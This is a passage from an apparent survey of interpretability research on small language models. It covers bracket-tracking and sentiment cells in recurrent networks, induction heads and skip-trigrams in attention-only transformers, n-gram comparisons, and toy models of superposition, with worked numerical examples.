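The networks may still use depth or distance. When the researchers instead removed directions found by the probes from the attention queries and keys, attention to the correct bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. The difference may arise because the probes read the residual stream after the final layer, where removing information would come too late to affect attention.

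Sharma and colleagues also copied activations from a run on a correct string into a run on a corrupted one. Copying them before the second layer's attention did not restore the correct answer, but copying them just after it always did. The researchers acknowledge that the later copies were guaranteed to work, because every subsequent step at that position depends only on the copied activations. The informative result is therefore that the earlier copies failed.

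The networks trained by Sharma and colleagues looked much more like the textbook method than those trained by Wen and colleagues. The tasks differed in several ways, including the number of bracket types and the length of the strings, so it is unclear why the networks differed. Even under the same conditions, one of the Sharma networks did the matching in its first layer instead of its second.

### Trying to break an explanation

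Sharma and colleagues trained four small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to make verbs agree with their subjects in simple template sentences. In three of them, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also used its first layer, so the researchers had to block attention in both layers. Someone who had trained only that network might have concluded that attention to the subject was unimportant.

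Ablations need to be compared with random removals of the same size and done before the step that might use the information. Even then, the results may fit more than one explanation, as they did for rearrangements. Researchers can then look for inputs on which the explanations predict different results. For the Clock and Pizza algorithms, these are pairs of numbers on nearly opposite sides of a circle.

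Longer inputs can also expose an incomplete algorithm. Wen and colleagues trained networks on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. The networks did much worse on strings of 400 to 500, so they had not learned a general matching method. A completed set of brackets at the start of a string should not affect which bracket has to close next. When the researchers added such sets during training and penalised any change in the predictions, the networks did better on long strings. A model trained on enwik8 could be tested in a similar way, by adding a finished link earlier in an article. This should barely change the probability the model gives to closing the current link.

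## Reading single cells in character-level recurrent networks

Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, reported that a network trained on Wikipedia closed the brackets it opened, a decade before Wen and colleagues trained transformers to match brackets. The network was an LSTM with seven layers of 700 cells and 21.3 million weights. Graves trained it on the first 96 million bytes of enwik8 and tested it on the rest, where it scored 1.67 bits per character, or 1.33 when it kept training on the test text during the test.

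Graves then had the network write Wikipedia pages, picking each byte at random according to the network's probabilities and feeding it back in as the next input. The text makes no sense beyond short phrases and contains invented names such as "Lochroom River". But the network closes parentheses, quotation marks, headings and XML tags, which Graves took as a clear sign of memory. The XML tags are weaker evidence than the rest because they come in a fixed order.

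The sample also mentions missiles often, because the last complete article in the training text was about intercontinental ballistic missiles. Anyone analysing that network would have had to separate the effects of recent training text from what the network had learned about Wikipedia in general.

Graves thought it futile to expect meaningful language from a machine whose only exposure to the world was text. Large language models have since proved this wrong. The evidence for memory has held up better. But generated text cannot show where a network records an open bracket, so later researchers looked for that in the activations.

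### Cells for quotations, lines and links

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM) with one to three layers and about 50,000 to 1.3 million parameters. They used Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, with 3.3 million characters of nearly pure prose, and 6.2 million characters of Linux source code. They avoided enwik8 because it mixes prose with markup.

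To see what a cell did, they coloured each character of a text according to the cell's value at that point. In a 2015 blog post, Karpathy did the same for a network trained on enwik8. Some cells followed recognisable patterns:

| Text | What the cell tracks | How its value behaves |
|---|---|---|
| *War and Peace* | Position in the line | Starts high and falls with each character until the next line break |
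| *War and Peace* | Quotations | On inside quotation marks, off outside |
| Linux code | Indentation | Rises as blocks of code become more deeply indented |
| Linux code | Conditions | On inside the parentheses after "if" |
| Wikipedia | Links | On between double square brackets |
| Wikipedia | Position in a link | Changes steadily from one end of the link to the other |

The quotation cell held its value through a passage of about 230 characters, although the training procedure went back only 100 characters to calculate each change to the weights. The researchers suggest that the cell learned from shorter quotations and generalised to longer ones. Researchers have also found line counting in the large language model Claude.

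Karpathy and colleagues also measured every gate in their networks. Some forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, and the researchers described the cells with these gates as nearly perfect at retaining information. But 0.9 is a loose threshold, since a gate fixed at that value would leave only 0.5% of a stored value after 50 characters. A gate would have to stay at about 0.997 to keep half of the value for 230 characters.

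In the blog post, Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had learned something interesting and interpretable, which would be about 26 in a layer of 512. He called some of these readings "slightly hand-wavy" because the network spreads its information over many cells.

### What the networks gained from memory

To test whether long memory improved the predictions, Karpathy and colleagues compared their networks with n-gram models, which predict from counts of short strings. The strongest n-gram model, which used the previous 20 characters, had a loss of 1.195 on *War and Peace*, against 1.077 for the best network. These losses are almost certainly in nats, which makes them about 1.72 and 1.55 bpc. The n-gram model took up 3 gigabytes and the largest network 11 megabytes. However, the n-gram formula was designed for words, so a version built for characters might have done better.

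The LSTM improved most over the n-gram model on characters that depend on distant text. In *War and Peace*, it was much better at predicting line breaks, which come about every 70 characters. In the Linux code, it was only slightly better at predicting the closing brace that ends a block of code when the opening brace was within 20 characters. Its advantage grew with distance up to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank.

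These gains would be expected if the network used its line and bracket cells. But Karpathy and colleagues did not test whether removing the line-position cell made predictions of line breaks worse, so they didn't show that the cell caused the gain.

They also sorted the mistakes of their best LSTM on *War and Peace*. They counted an error whenever the network gave the correct character a probability below 0.5, which happened for 42% of the test text. They then removed one type of error after another, so the shares depend partly on the order:

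| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| An n-gram model using at most nine characters gets it right | 18% |
| The word, or part of it, appeared recently | 6% |
| The word is rare or absent in the training text | 9% |
| The character follows a space, quotation mark or line break | 37% |
| Everything else | 30% |

The first row amounts to about 25,000 mistakes that simple counting would have avoided. The second row includes mistakes on names. If the network failed to predict "Mary" the first time, it usually failed in nearly the same way the next time, even though the name was now in the recent text.

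The best LSTM made about 44,000 fewer errors than one with a twenty-sixth as many parameters, but an n-gram model could have fixed 36,000 of the errors it eliminated. The researchers concluded that reducing other types of error might require new designs as well as larger networks. Attention, a later design, lets a network look directly back at the first use of a name such as "Mary" when the name is repeated.

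### The sentiment unit

The best-known single unit comes from a much larger network. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained the network at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon product reviews totaling 38 billion bytes. It had one layer of 4,096 units and reached 1.12 bits per byte after a month of training. Its design, the multiplicative LSTM, lets the current character change how the network processes its previous state. *Multiplicative LSTM for sequence modelling* (2016) had earlier tested the design on enwik8.

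Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through the finished network and trained a simple classifier to tell positive from negative using the units' final values. They penalised the classifier for relying on many units, and noticed that it relied mostly on one. Using that unit alone, they could classify 92.30% of a set of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096. They concluded that the network stored almost everything it retained about sentiment in that unit's value.

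The cell's value changes as the network reads. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) gives the example "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film". The value drops after "lost" and drops further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews, and the text became mostly positive or mostly negative. This is better evidence than a coloured plot because it shows that the unit affects the output. The negative setting still produced some positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The researchers published sample reviews but did not measure how often the intervention worked.

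Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned how special the unit was. They trained classifiers with and without it:

| Units available to the classifier | Accuracy on single sentences | Accuracy on IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| The sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 91.46% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 91.77% |

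Removing the sentiment unit made almost no difference. On the single sentences, 100 units chosen at random usually did better than the sentiment unit alone, so the other units also hold plenty of information about sentiment. However, a similar unit appeared when Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new network, with positive and negative reversed, so the original was not a fluke of one training run.

This experiment removed the unit from the classifier but not from the network. The other units had processed each review with the sentiment unit in place and could have picked up information from it. Neither team reported a more direct test, which would hold the unit at zero while the network reads and measure the increase in bits per byte.

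Donnelly and Roegiest also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence. The accuracy of the classifier that used every unit's final value fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole sentence still scored 89.13%. The final values evidently depend heavily on the last few words. Radford and colleagues had described the sentiment unit as tracking local sentiment, which is more accurate than saying it tracks the sentiment of the whole review.

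Radford and colleagues suggested that LSTMs may favour single-unit features because their gates act on each unit separately. Researchers who study transformers usually look instead for a direction in the activations, which can involve many units. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a direction for sentiment in the residual stream of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, along with neurons that add to it. One neuron seems to respond to "however" after something negative, and another to negative words after a contraction such as "don't". The paper calls these examples anecdotal.

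### Why a readable cell is not an explanation

Karpathy picked out the readable cells by eye, after seeing their values on particular texts. Labels chosen this way can be too narrow. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes a "horse racing" neuron that responded to racing in general when tested on new sentences. A quotation cell could likewise respond to something that usually accompanies quotations, such as the style of spoken dialogue. *Character Eyes* (2019) reduces the problem of hand-picking cells by measuring every hidden unit in character-level LSTMs that label parts of speech. Measuring when a unit is active still doesn't explain what causes the activity.

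That explanation has to come from the update rule. Karpathy and colleagues note that it is easy to write weights by hand for a cell that tracks quotations. For example, the cell could store +1 inside a quotation and −1 outside:

- At an ordinary character, the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so the cell keeps its value.
- At a quotation mark, the forget gate is 0 and the input gate is 1, so the cell takes the candidate value.
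- The weights give the candidate value the opposite sign to the cell's previous output, so the stored value flips.

A trained cell could produce the same coloured plot without following the rule above. In the upper layers of an LSTM with 512 cells per layer, each cell has 4,096 incoming weights, because its three gates and its candidate value each depend on 512 cells in the same layer and 512 in the layer below. To show that the cell follows the rule, a researcher would have to work out what the other cells contribute, or show that they don't matter. Karpathy and colleagues plotted their cells' values but did not trace the weights that produced them.

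The link cell can turn on only at the second square bracket, so something else in the network must record that the first has appeared. Karpathy guessed that another cell does this. To explain the link cell fully, one would have to find what keeps this record, explain how it works, and do the same for whatever it depends on.

### Describing the whole hidden state

Some researchers have described how the entire hidden state moves rather than what each cell means. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) does this for networks trained to label text as positive or negative. The researchers first looked for fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point, the update approximately multiplies any small change to the state by a matrix. A change along one of the matrix's eigenvectors is multiplied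 by the same number, λ, at every step. If λ is 0.5, only about a thousandth of the change remains after ten steps, whereas if λ is 1, the change persists.

In these networks, the fixed points lay approximately along a line. Positive words pushed the network's state one way along the line and negative words pushed it the other way, so the state's position served as a running total of sentiment. Moving along such a line can change hundreds of cells at once, in which case no single cell would reveal the line.

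A follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), deals with words that change the meaning of other words. In one artificial task, "extremely" strengthened only the next word and "not" reversed the next four. A trained GRU again stored the running total along a line with λ close to 1. It also had directions with smaller values of λ, along which the effects of "extremely" and "not" faded.

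These accounts cover the update rule, which the coloured plots leave out, but the networks had an easier task than predicting text. With two labels, a network needs one running total. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), N labels require N − 1 dimensions, so three labels need two dimensions and form a triangle. A network trained on enwik8 has to store spelling, open links, the article's topic and much else at once.

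*Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) also studies next-character prediction, using a network of only 12 hidden units. The researchers looked for recurring patterns across all the units together. Their equations include no nonlinear function in the update, so the hidden state is a weighted sum of past characters. This makes the network much easier to analyse than an LSTM, but much less capable.

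Recurrent networks have returned at large scale as state-space models such as Mamba, which carry a state from one word piece to the next. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tested whether that state contains ideas the model needs but hasn't written. In one prompt, the model must say what borders the north of the US state where the Space Needle stands, which requires it to identify Washington first. In every group of tests on Mamba-2, a method that read such ideas from the recurrent state did better than methods that read the residual stream or the output scores. Whether editing the state changed the model's answer depended on the task, the type of edit and its location.

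### Byte-level models since 2025

In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied a billion-parameter model that reads raw bytes and has three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers. They had it copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words and stayed on the same position for several bytes in a row. The model seems to gather information about each word at the word's end.

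To test this, Wang and colleagues averaged the activations within short segments of text and ran 7 of the 28 layers on the averages alone. The model did nearly as well as before, without retraining. The same change badly damaged a comparable model that reads word pieces. However, a separate model had chosen the segments. The test therefore shows that these layers can work with local averages, but it doesn't show that the model divides text in the same places. The model also had help learning about groups of bytes, because it received extra information about short byte strings and predicted four bytes at a time for the first 30% of training.

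The model's loss was almost zero on many bytes and highest near the boundaries between segments. Karpathy and colleagues found much the same in 2015, with the largest group of errors coming at the start of words.

Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, investigated which parts of a model need to work on individual bytes. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch and let some components act only once per word in the middle ten layers. After further training on spelling tasks, such as inserting a letter into a word, the models scored:

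| Attention acts on | MLPs act on | Spelling score |
|---|---|---|
| Every byte | Every byte | 94.0% |
| Every byte | Words | 64.0% |
| Words | Every byte | 1.4% |
| Words | Words | 0.0% |

All four models had similar scores on general language tests. Attention to individual bytes therefore mattered much more for spelling than byte-level MLPs did, although the experiment doesn't show what the attention heads compute. The gap was smaller in 24-layer models trained on four times as much text. One with 18 word-level layers scored 91.6%, compared with 97.5% for a model that worked on bytes throughout. However, the model with word-level layers also had six full byte-level layers, while the smaller models had two.

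## Tracing paths through one- and two-layer transformers

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out what attention heads compute in transformers with at most two layers. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, trained these models on ordinary text but left out the MLPs, which they had found much harder to understand. Without MLPs, the only complicated step is computing the attention weights. Once the model has computed them for a given text, the rest is multiplication and addition, apart from the usual rescaling. The network's output is therefore the sum of contributions from separate paths, each leading from an input token (a word or word piece) to the final scores.

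### From pairs to skip-trigrams

A transformer with no layers has only two matrices. W_E turns the current token into a vector in the residual stream, and W_U turns the stream into one score for each possible next token:

scores = W_U W_E t

Here t is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the current token. The product W_U W_E is a table of token pairs, and at best it records how often each token follows another, known as bigram statistics. On enwik8, a program that uses only the previous byte scores 3.75 bpc, so a byte-level network with no layers should do about as well. Larger transformers also contain this direct path, and in them it often covers pairs that no general rule predicts, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

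An attention layer adds one term for each head:

scores at position i = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σ over heads Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_U W_O W_V W_E tⱼ

Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j. The softmax formula calculates it from attention scores:

attention score = tᵢᵀ W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E tⱼ

W_Q, W_K and W_V produce the head's queries, keys and values, and W_O transforms the averaged values. Multiplying out the matrices gives two tables per head. The QK table, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, shows how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token. The OV table, W_U W_O W_V W_E, shows how attending to a token changes the score of each possible next token.

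For a small example, take an alphabet of "(", "x" and ")" and a residual stream of two numbers. W_E turns "(" into (1, 0), "x" into (0, 1) and ")" into (−1, 0), and W_U uses the same three vectors to calculate scores. Suppose one head has:

W_Qᵀ W_K = rows (0, 0) and (3, 0)

W_O W_V = rows (−2, 0) and (0, 0)

If the current character is "x", multiplying (0, 1) by the QK matrix gives (3, 0). Multiplying that by the vector for "(" gives an attention score of 3. The OV matrix turns "(" into (−2, 0), which adds 2 to the score of ")" and subtracts 2 from the score of "(". The full results when the current character is "x" are:

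| Earlier character | Attention score | Effect on "(" | Effect on "x" | Effect on ")" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ) | −3 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

In the text "(x", the softmax turns the scores 3 and 0 into weights of 0.95 and 0.05, so the head adds about 1.9 to the score of ")". Elhage and colleagues call this kind of pattern a skip-trigram. It consists of an earlier token, a gap of any length, the current token and the predicted next token. Here the earlier token is "(", the current token is "x" and the predicted token is ")". The head still adds 1.8 to the score of ")" after "(x)x", although the bracket has already closed.

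### Reading a trained one-layer model

In trained one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues searched the two tables for their largest entries. Most of the heads mainly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised the score of that same token in places where it could plausibly come next. Some copying made up for the way the vocabulary splits words. " Ralph" is one token with a space before it, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". After "R", some heads attended to an earlier " Ralph" and predicted "alph". Other entries held facts. For example, after "K", attending to an earlier "Israel" raised the score of "nes", which continues the word "Knesset".

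To count the copying heads, the researchers calculated the eigenvalues of each head's OV table. Each eigenvector is a weighted group of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means that attending to the group raises that group's scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads were copying. The measure isn't conclusive, because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens when the head attends to them.

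The tables also explain some of the model's odd mistakes. A head has one table for earlier and current tokens and another for earlier and next tokens, so it can't store every three-way combination separately. If one head raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at", it must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". The researchers often found such errors in the tables but did not measure how much they added to the loss.

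Elhage and colleagues asked whether this amounts to fully understanding a one-layer model. They compared it to understanding a huge database, where nothing about the algorithm remains mysterious but nobody could hold the contents in mind. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, whereas the head it describes typically has only about 197,000 weights of its own.

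### The objection to skip-trigrams

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, objected that a one-layer transformer can do things that no set of skip-trigrams can. His example has only four possible strings:

- ACQT
- ADQF
- BCQF
- BDQT

The task is to predict the last character from the first three. Neither of the first two characters helps by itself, because T and F are equally common after each of them. Adding their separate effects doesn't help either. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts that A, B, C and D add to the score of T relative to F. Predicting every string correctly requires a + c and b + d to be positive, and a + d and b + c to be negative. But both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, which can't be positive and negative at once. Q adds the same amount to every string, so it makes no difference.

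Two attention heads can solve the task. The first attends almost entirely to B whenever B is present, and it then adds nothing because B's entries in its OV table are zero. When the string begins with A instead, this head attends to C or D, and predicts T for C and F for D. The second head likewise attends to A and adds nothing when A is present. When the string begins with B, it predicts F for C and T for D.

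A head's attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to one token means less to the others. The effect of a skip-trigram can therefore depend on every other token in the text. Shlegeris imagined a head that suggests related nouns in news articles. When the text is code, the head attends to programming keywords instead and adds nothing. Someone who read only its noun entries would not realise that it stops suggesting nouns in code. He concluded that nobody can say what one attention score does without knowing the other scores and what kinds of text the model reads.

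In reply, one of the framework's authors described the effect as competition between skip-trigrams and compared it to chemistry. A protein that binds strongly to a target can block a weaker one, but each still has its own binding strength. The author had known that skip-trigrams compete, but hadn't realised that competition could produce behaviour like that in the example. The author also defended studying weights without tying the explanation to particular texts, because the aim is to know whether a model will be safe in unfamiliar situations. In an early project on arithmetic, the author had found promising patterns by looking only at arithmetic expressions, but the explanation failed on the full range of training text.

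The mathematical objection is correct and undisputed in the reply, but how much it matters for real text is less clear. Some researchers tried to measure this, and Shlegeris reported that bigrams and skip-trigrams described the model only moderately well. Another commenter listed other behaviours that one-layer models probably have, such as attending less to distant tokens and recognising the type of document from a few typical words.

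Anthropic researchers designed a one-layer task that they thought required interference between several heads, but one head that copies and one that does the opposite can solve it exactly. A comment on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* speculates that the researchers missed this solution because they were still thinking of the model as a set of skip-trigrams.

### How two layers make an induction head

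In a two-layer model, second-layer heads can use what first-layer heads have added to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. Composition can affect a head's queries or keys, which changes where the head attends, or its values, which changes what it copies. In the small model they analysed, the important composition was in the keys, and it produced induction heads.

An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. It needs a first-layer head that always attends to the previous token. If P is that head's W_O W_V, the stream at position j contains both W_E tⱼ, for the token there, and P W_E tⱼ₋₁, for the token before it. The attention score of a second-layer head then includes the term:

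tᵢᵀ W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P W_E tⱼ₋₁

This term compares the current token with the token just before position j. If the matrices make the term large when the two tokens match, the head attends to the position after an earlier copy of the current token. The head's OV table then copies the token at that position. A single layer can't easily do this, because each of its keys depends only on the token at the key's own position.

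Consider a character-level model reading "Mary Ma". Suppose a match gives an attention score of 5 and everything else gives 0:

| Position | Character | Previous character, added by the first layer | Score from the final "a" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | none | 0 | 0.006 |
| 2 | a | M | 0 | 0.006 |
| 3 | r | a | 5 | 0.961 |
| 4 | y | r | 0 | 0.006 |
| 5 | space | y | 0 | 0.006 |
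| 6 | M | space | 0 | 0.006 |
| 7 | a | M | 0 | 0.006 |

The head attends to "r", the character that followed the first "a", and raises the score for "r" as the next character. After "Mar", it would find the position after the first "r" and predict "y". Karpathy's LSTMs lacked this ability when they failed to predict a name that had already appeared.

In a longer passage, "a" would have appeared many times already, followed by different characters, and this simple head would divide its attention among them. A character-level model would therefore need to match several characters at once to copy names reliably. Elhage and colleagues found longer matches in some word-piece models, where a first-layer head attended further back than the previous token.

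In the best test, the researchers repeated a random sequence of tokens three times, so that the model could not rely on which tokens usually follow each other. The induction heads still attended to the correct positions. For every induction head, the eigenvalues of both the matching table and the copying table were mostly positive, which also fitted the explanation.

Heads can also combine by passing along values, with one head copying something that another has already copied. To measure how much these paths mattered, the researchers fixed all the attention weights and reran the model without them, and the loss barely changed. The remaining parts of the model were the bigram table, many heads that acted roughly like skip-trigrams, and the induction heads.

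The published diagram of how the heads combined made the model look simpler than it was. A software error had hidden some of the composition, and the correction showed that two induction heads also used a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Shlegeris later questioned how much induction heads do besides induction. The author who had replied to him thought most were mainly induction heads, but based this on an informal look at many random examples of text.

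The tests support the mechanism, but they don't show how well someone could rebuild the model from the description, because Elhage and colleagues did not replace the heads with hand-written rules and measure the loss. Large language models also contain induction heads, but about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters are in MLPs, which this analysis leaves out.

### How far simple counts go

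A researcher can measure how closely a transformer's outputs match simple statistics of its training text, without tracing weights. Nguyen (2024, Google DeepMind) did this in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*. Ordinary n-gram rules count what followed the last few tokens in the training text. Nguyen's rules could keep each of the last seven tokens, drop it or treat it as a wildcard that matches anything, which gave several hundred rules. For "the tired dog", for example, a rule could count what followed "the", then any word, then "dog".

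For each prediction by the transformer, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to it and checked whether both ranked the same token first:

| | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the transformer | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
| Agreement with the closest of all the rules | 78.9% | 67.7% |
| Agreement with the closest rule that keeps only the most recent tokens | 65.2% | 52.7% |
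| Agreement with one fixed rule | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| How often the transformer predicted the actual next token | 69.6% | 54.9% |

The fixed rule uses the longest recent sequence, up to seven tokens, that also occurs in the training text. It is the only one of these methods that could predict text without the transformer. The higher figures come from choosing a rule after seeing the transformer's answer, and the method gives no way to tell in advance which rule will fit. Nguyen therefore calls the results descriptions rather than explanations.

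Agreement on the top token also doesn't measure differences in the other probabilities. Even when Nguyen chose rules to minimize the overall difference, about 27% of the probability was on different tokens for TinyStories, and 39% for Wikipedia. These figures can't be converted into bits per character, because a rule based on raw counts gives zero probability to any token that never followed the matching text in training. If that token occurs, encoding it would take infinitely many bits.

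The rules were more useful for identifying which predictions are simple. Nguyen trained the same model five times, with the data in a different order each time. When the five models agreed closely on a prediction, some rule usually came close to it, even if the exact sequence was rare in training. During training, the model's predictions first moved towards those of rules that used up to four tokens and later moved away from them, while continuing to approach those of rules that used six or seven.

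Larger models seem to rely less on any one simple count. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares the Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same text, and reports that the correlation with five-token statistics fell from 0.57 at 70 million parameters to 0.44 at 2.8 billion. Nguyen found almost no change in agreement on TinyStories between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. These results are compatible because Nguyen chose the best of several hundred rules for each prediction, which can hide a shift from one rule to another.

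Some of these statistics can be traced to specific parts of the network. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) identifies parameters in trained language models that are necessary and sufficient for bigram predictions, and finds that they matter to the models' overall performance. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites earlier work on OPT, another family of language models, which found neurons that seem dedicated to particular n-grams, with more of them in larger models.

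Better statistical models can also compete with small transformers. *What's in a Tree* (2026) tests "tree-grams", which combine tokens in a hierarchy instead of storing a separate count for every sequence. Tree-grams had a lower loss on short contexts than transformers with the same number of parameters, context length and training steps, but deeper transformers did better on longer contexts. A count-based explanation is therefore most likely to be inadequate where a prediction depends on distant text, which is also where composition between layers can help.

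### Rewriting a model as ordinary code

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, proposed the more demanding goal of learning enough to sketch an ordinary Python program that could talk without any automatic training. He compared his understanding of how GPT-4 talks to a 17th-century scholar's understanding of a moving car. A list of every part in the car would not help that scholar much without the idea of a combustion engine.

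Readers suggested starting with a TinyStories model, and one proposed rewriting it as code with many lookup tables. The rewrite would use sparse autoencoders for the attention layers and transcoders for the MLPs. Transcoders re-express what an MLP does as a few active features at a time. Another reader suggested choosing a network whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 and removing the connections that make no difference on the training text.

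The same reader expected the resulting program to be tens or hundreds of megabytes of tangled code. The one-layer TinyStories model has 21 million parameters, which take 42 MB at two bytes each, so the program could easily be larger than the network. Reading a sample of it might still show how the network produces a few particular sentences.

Others doubted that the "engine" Bushnaq was looking for exists. A short program might capture disappointingly little, and an accurate one might be too complicated for anyone to follow. One reader asked how much performance the program could lose, on how wide a range of tasks, and how many lines of code it could have. Without such limits, the fixed rule that agreed with Nguyen's TinyStories model 56.7% of the time might already count as a rewrite.

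The reader who proposed the lookup tables at first dismissed the one-layer model as little more than bigrams, trigrams and slightly more complicated patterns that could teach nothing about GPT-4. After generating some stories, the reader decided that explaining it would be a decent research project. The one-layer model's stories kept to the same names and topics but didn't follow a coherent plot. In one, a girl called Chloe went out for a walk and was soon flying. A two-layer model produced a much more consistent story about a bear and a bird. Another reader preferred three or four layers, so that at least one layer would be neither the first nor the last.

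Researchers have since produced better material for such a project. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation* (2025) introduces SimpleStories, a replacement for TinyStories, along with a set of trained models intended partly for interpretability. Its creators had found duplicates, encoding errors and graphic violence in TinyStories.

Neuroexplicit's *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a method for converting some trained transformers into RASP, a programming language designed to match the operations of a transformer. Researchers could already turn any RASP program into a transformer, but not the reverse. The method rewrites the network's internal calculations in a more convenient form, then searches for the parts that matter. It has recovered short, readable programs from transformers that work on inputs longer than those they were trained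 on. These transformers are the most likely to have learned a simple general algorithm, and no such algorithm is known for writing children's stories.

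## Superposition and the weights it makes hard to read

The attention-only models of 2021 had no MLPs, so analysing them did not require explaining individual neurons, which is often hard. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly.

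### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using a network that compresses a list of n numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each number in x is the strength of one feature, such as a mention of a particular person. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the narrow layer. The network uses the same directions to read the features back, then adds a bias b and turns negative results into zero. Most features are absent from most text, so xᵢ is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error multiplied by each feature's importance, Iᵢ:

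loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², averaged over inputs

In the smallest interesting case, there are two features and one dimension. The network could store the first feature and always output the average value for the second. Or it could set W to (1, −1), so that the first feature raises h and the second lowers it. If only the first is active, with a strength of 0.9, the outputs are ReLU(0.9) = 0.9 and ReLU(−0.9) = 0, which match the inputs exactly. Errors arise only when both features are active. For example, strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 give h = 0.5, so the outputs are 0.5 and 0.

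If the two features are independent, equally important and active with probability d, dropping one costs d/3 − d²/4 on average, while storing both this way costs d²/3:

| How often each feature is active | Loss from dropping one | Loss from storing both |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Storing both is better when d is below 4/7, or about 57%. Elhage and colleagues made similar calculations for features of unequal importance and trained networks to check them. As the features became sparser, the networks switched abruptly from one strategy to the other.

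The ReLU is essential. Without it, the loss behaves like the sum of two terms:

Σ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)², where the second sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j

The first term shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is interference, the cost of directions that overlap, and in a linear network it always cancels any gain from storing more than m features. With the ReLU, when a single feature is active at full strength, the two terms become:

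Σ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

A negative overlap no longer adds error, because the ReLU removes it. A negative bias can also remove a small positive overlap. Sparsity matters because it makes inputs with one active feature much more common than inputs with several.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained the network on five features of unequal importance with a two-dimensional narrow layer. The result depended on the sparsity:

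| Sparsity | What the network stores |
|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | The four most important, as two pairs of opposite directions |
| 90% | All five, as a pentagon |

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. For directions of length 1, the overlaps are therefore 0.31 and −0.81. The ReLU deals with the −0.81, but the 0.31 makes two absent features appear faintly present. The network reduces this error with a slightly negative bias, and it lengthens the directions to compensate. For example, suppose the bias is −0.2 and the squared length is 1.2:

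| | No bias, length 1 | With the bias and longer directions |
|---|---|---|
| Active feature with strength 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each of its two neighbours | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Active feature with strength 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Each of its two neighbours | 0.15 | 0 |

The bias makes the false signals smaller, but weak features now come out too weak.

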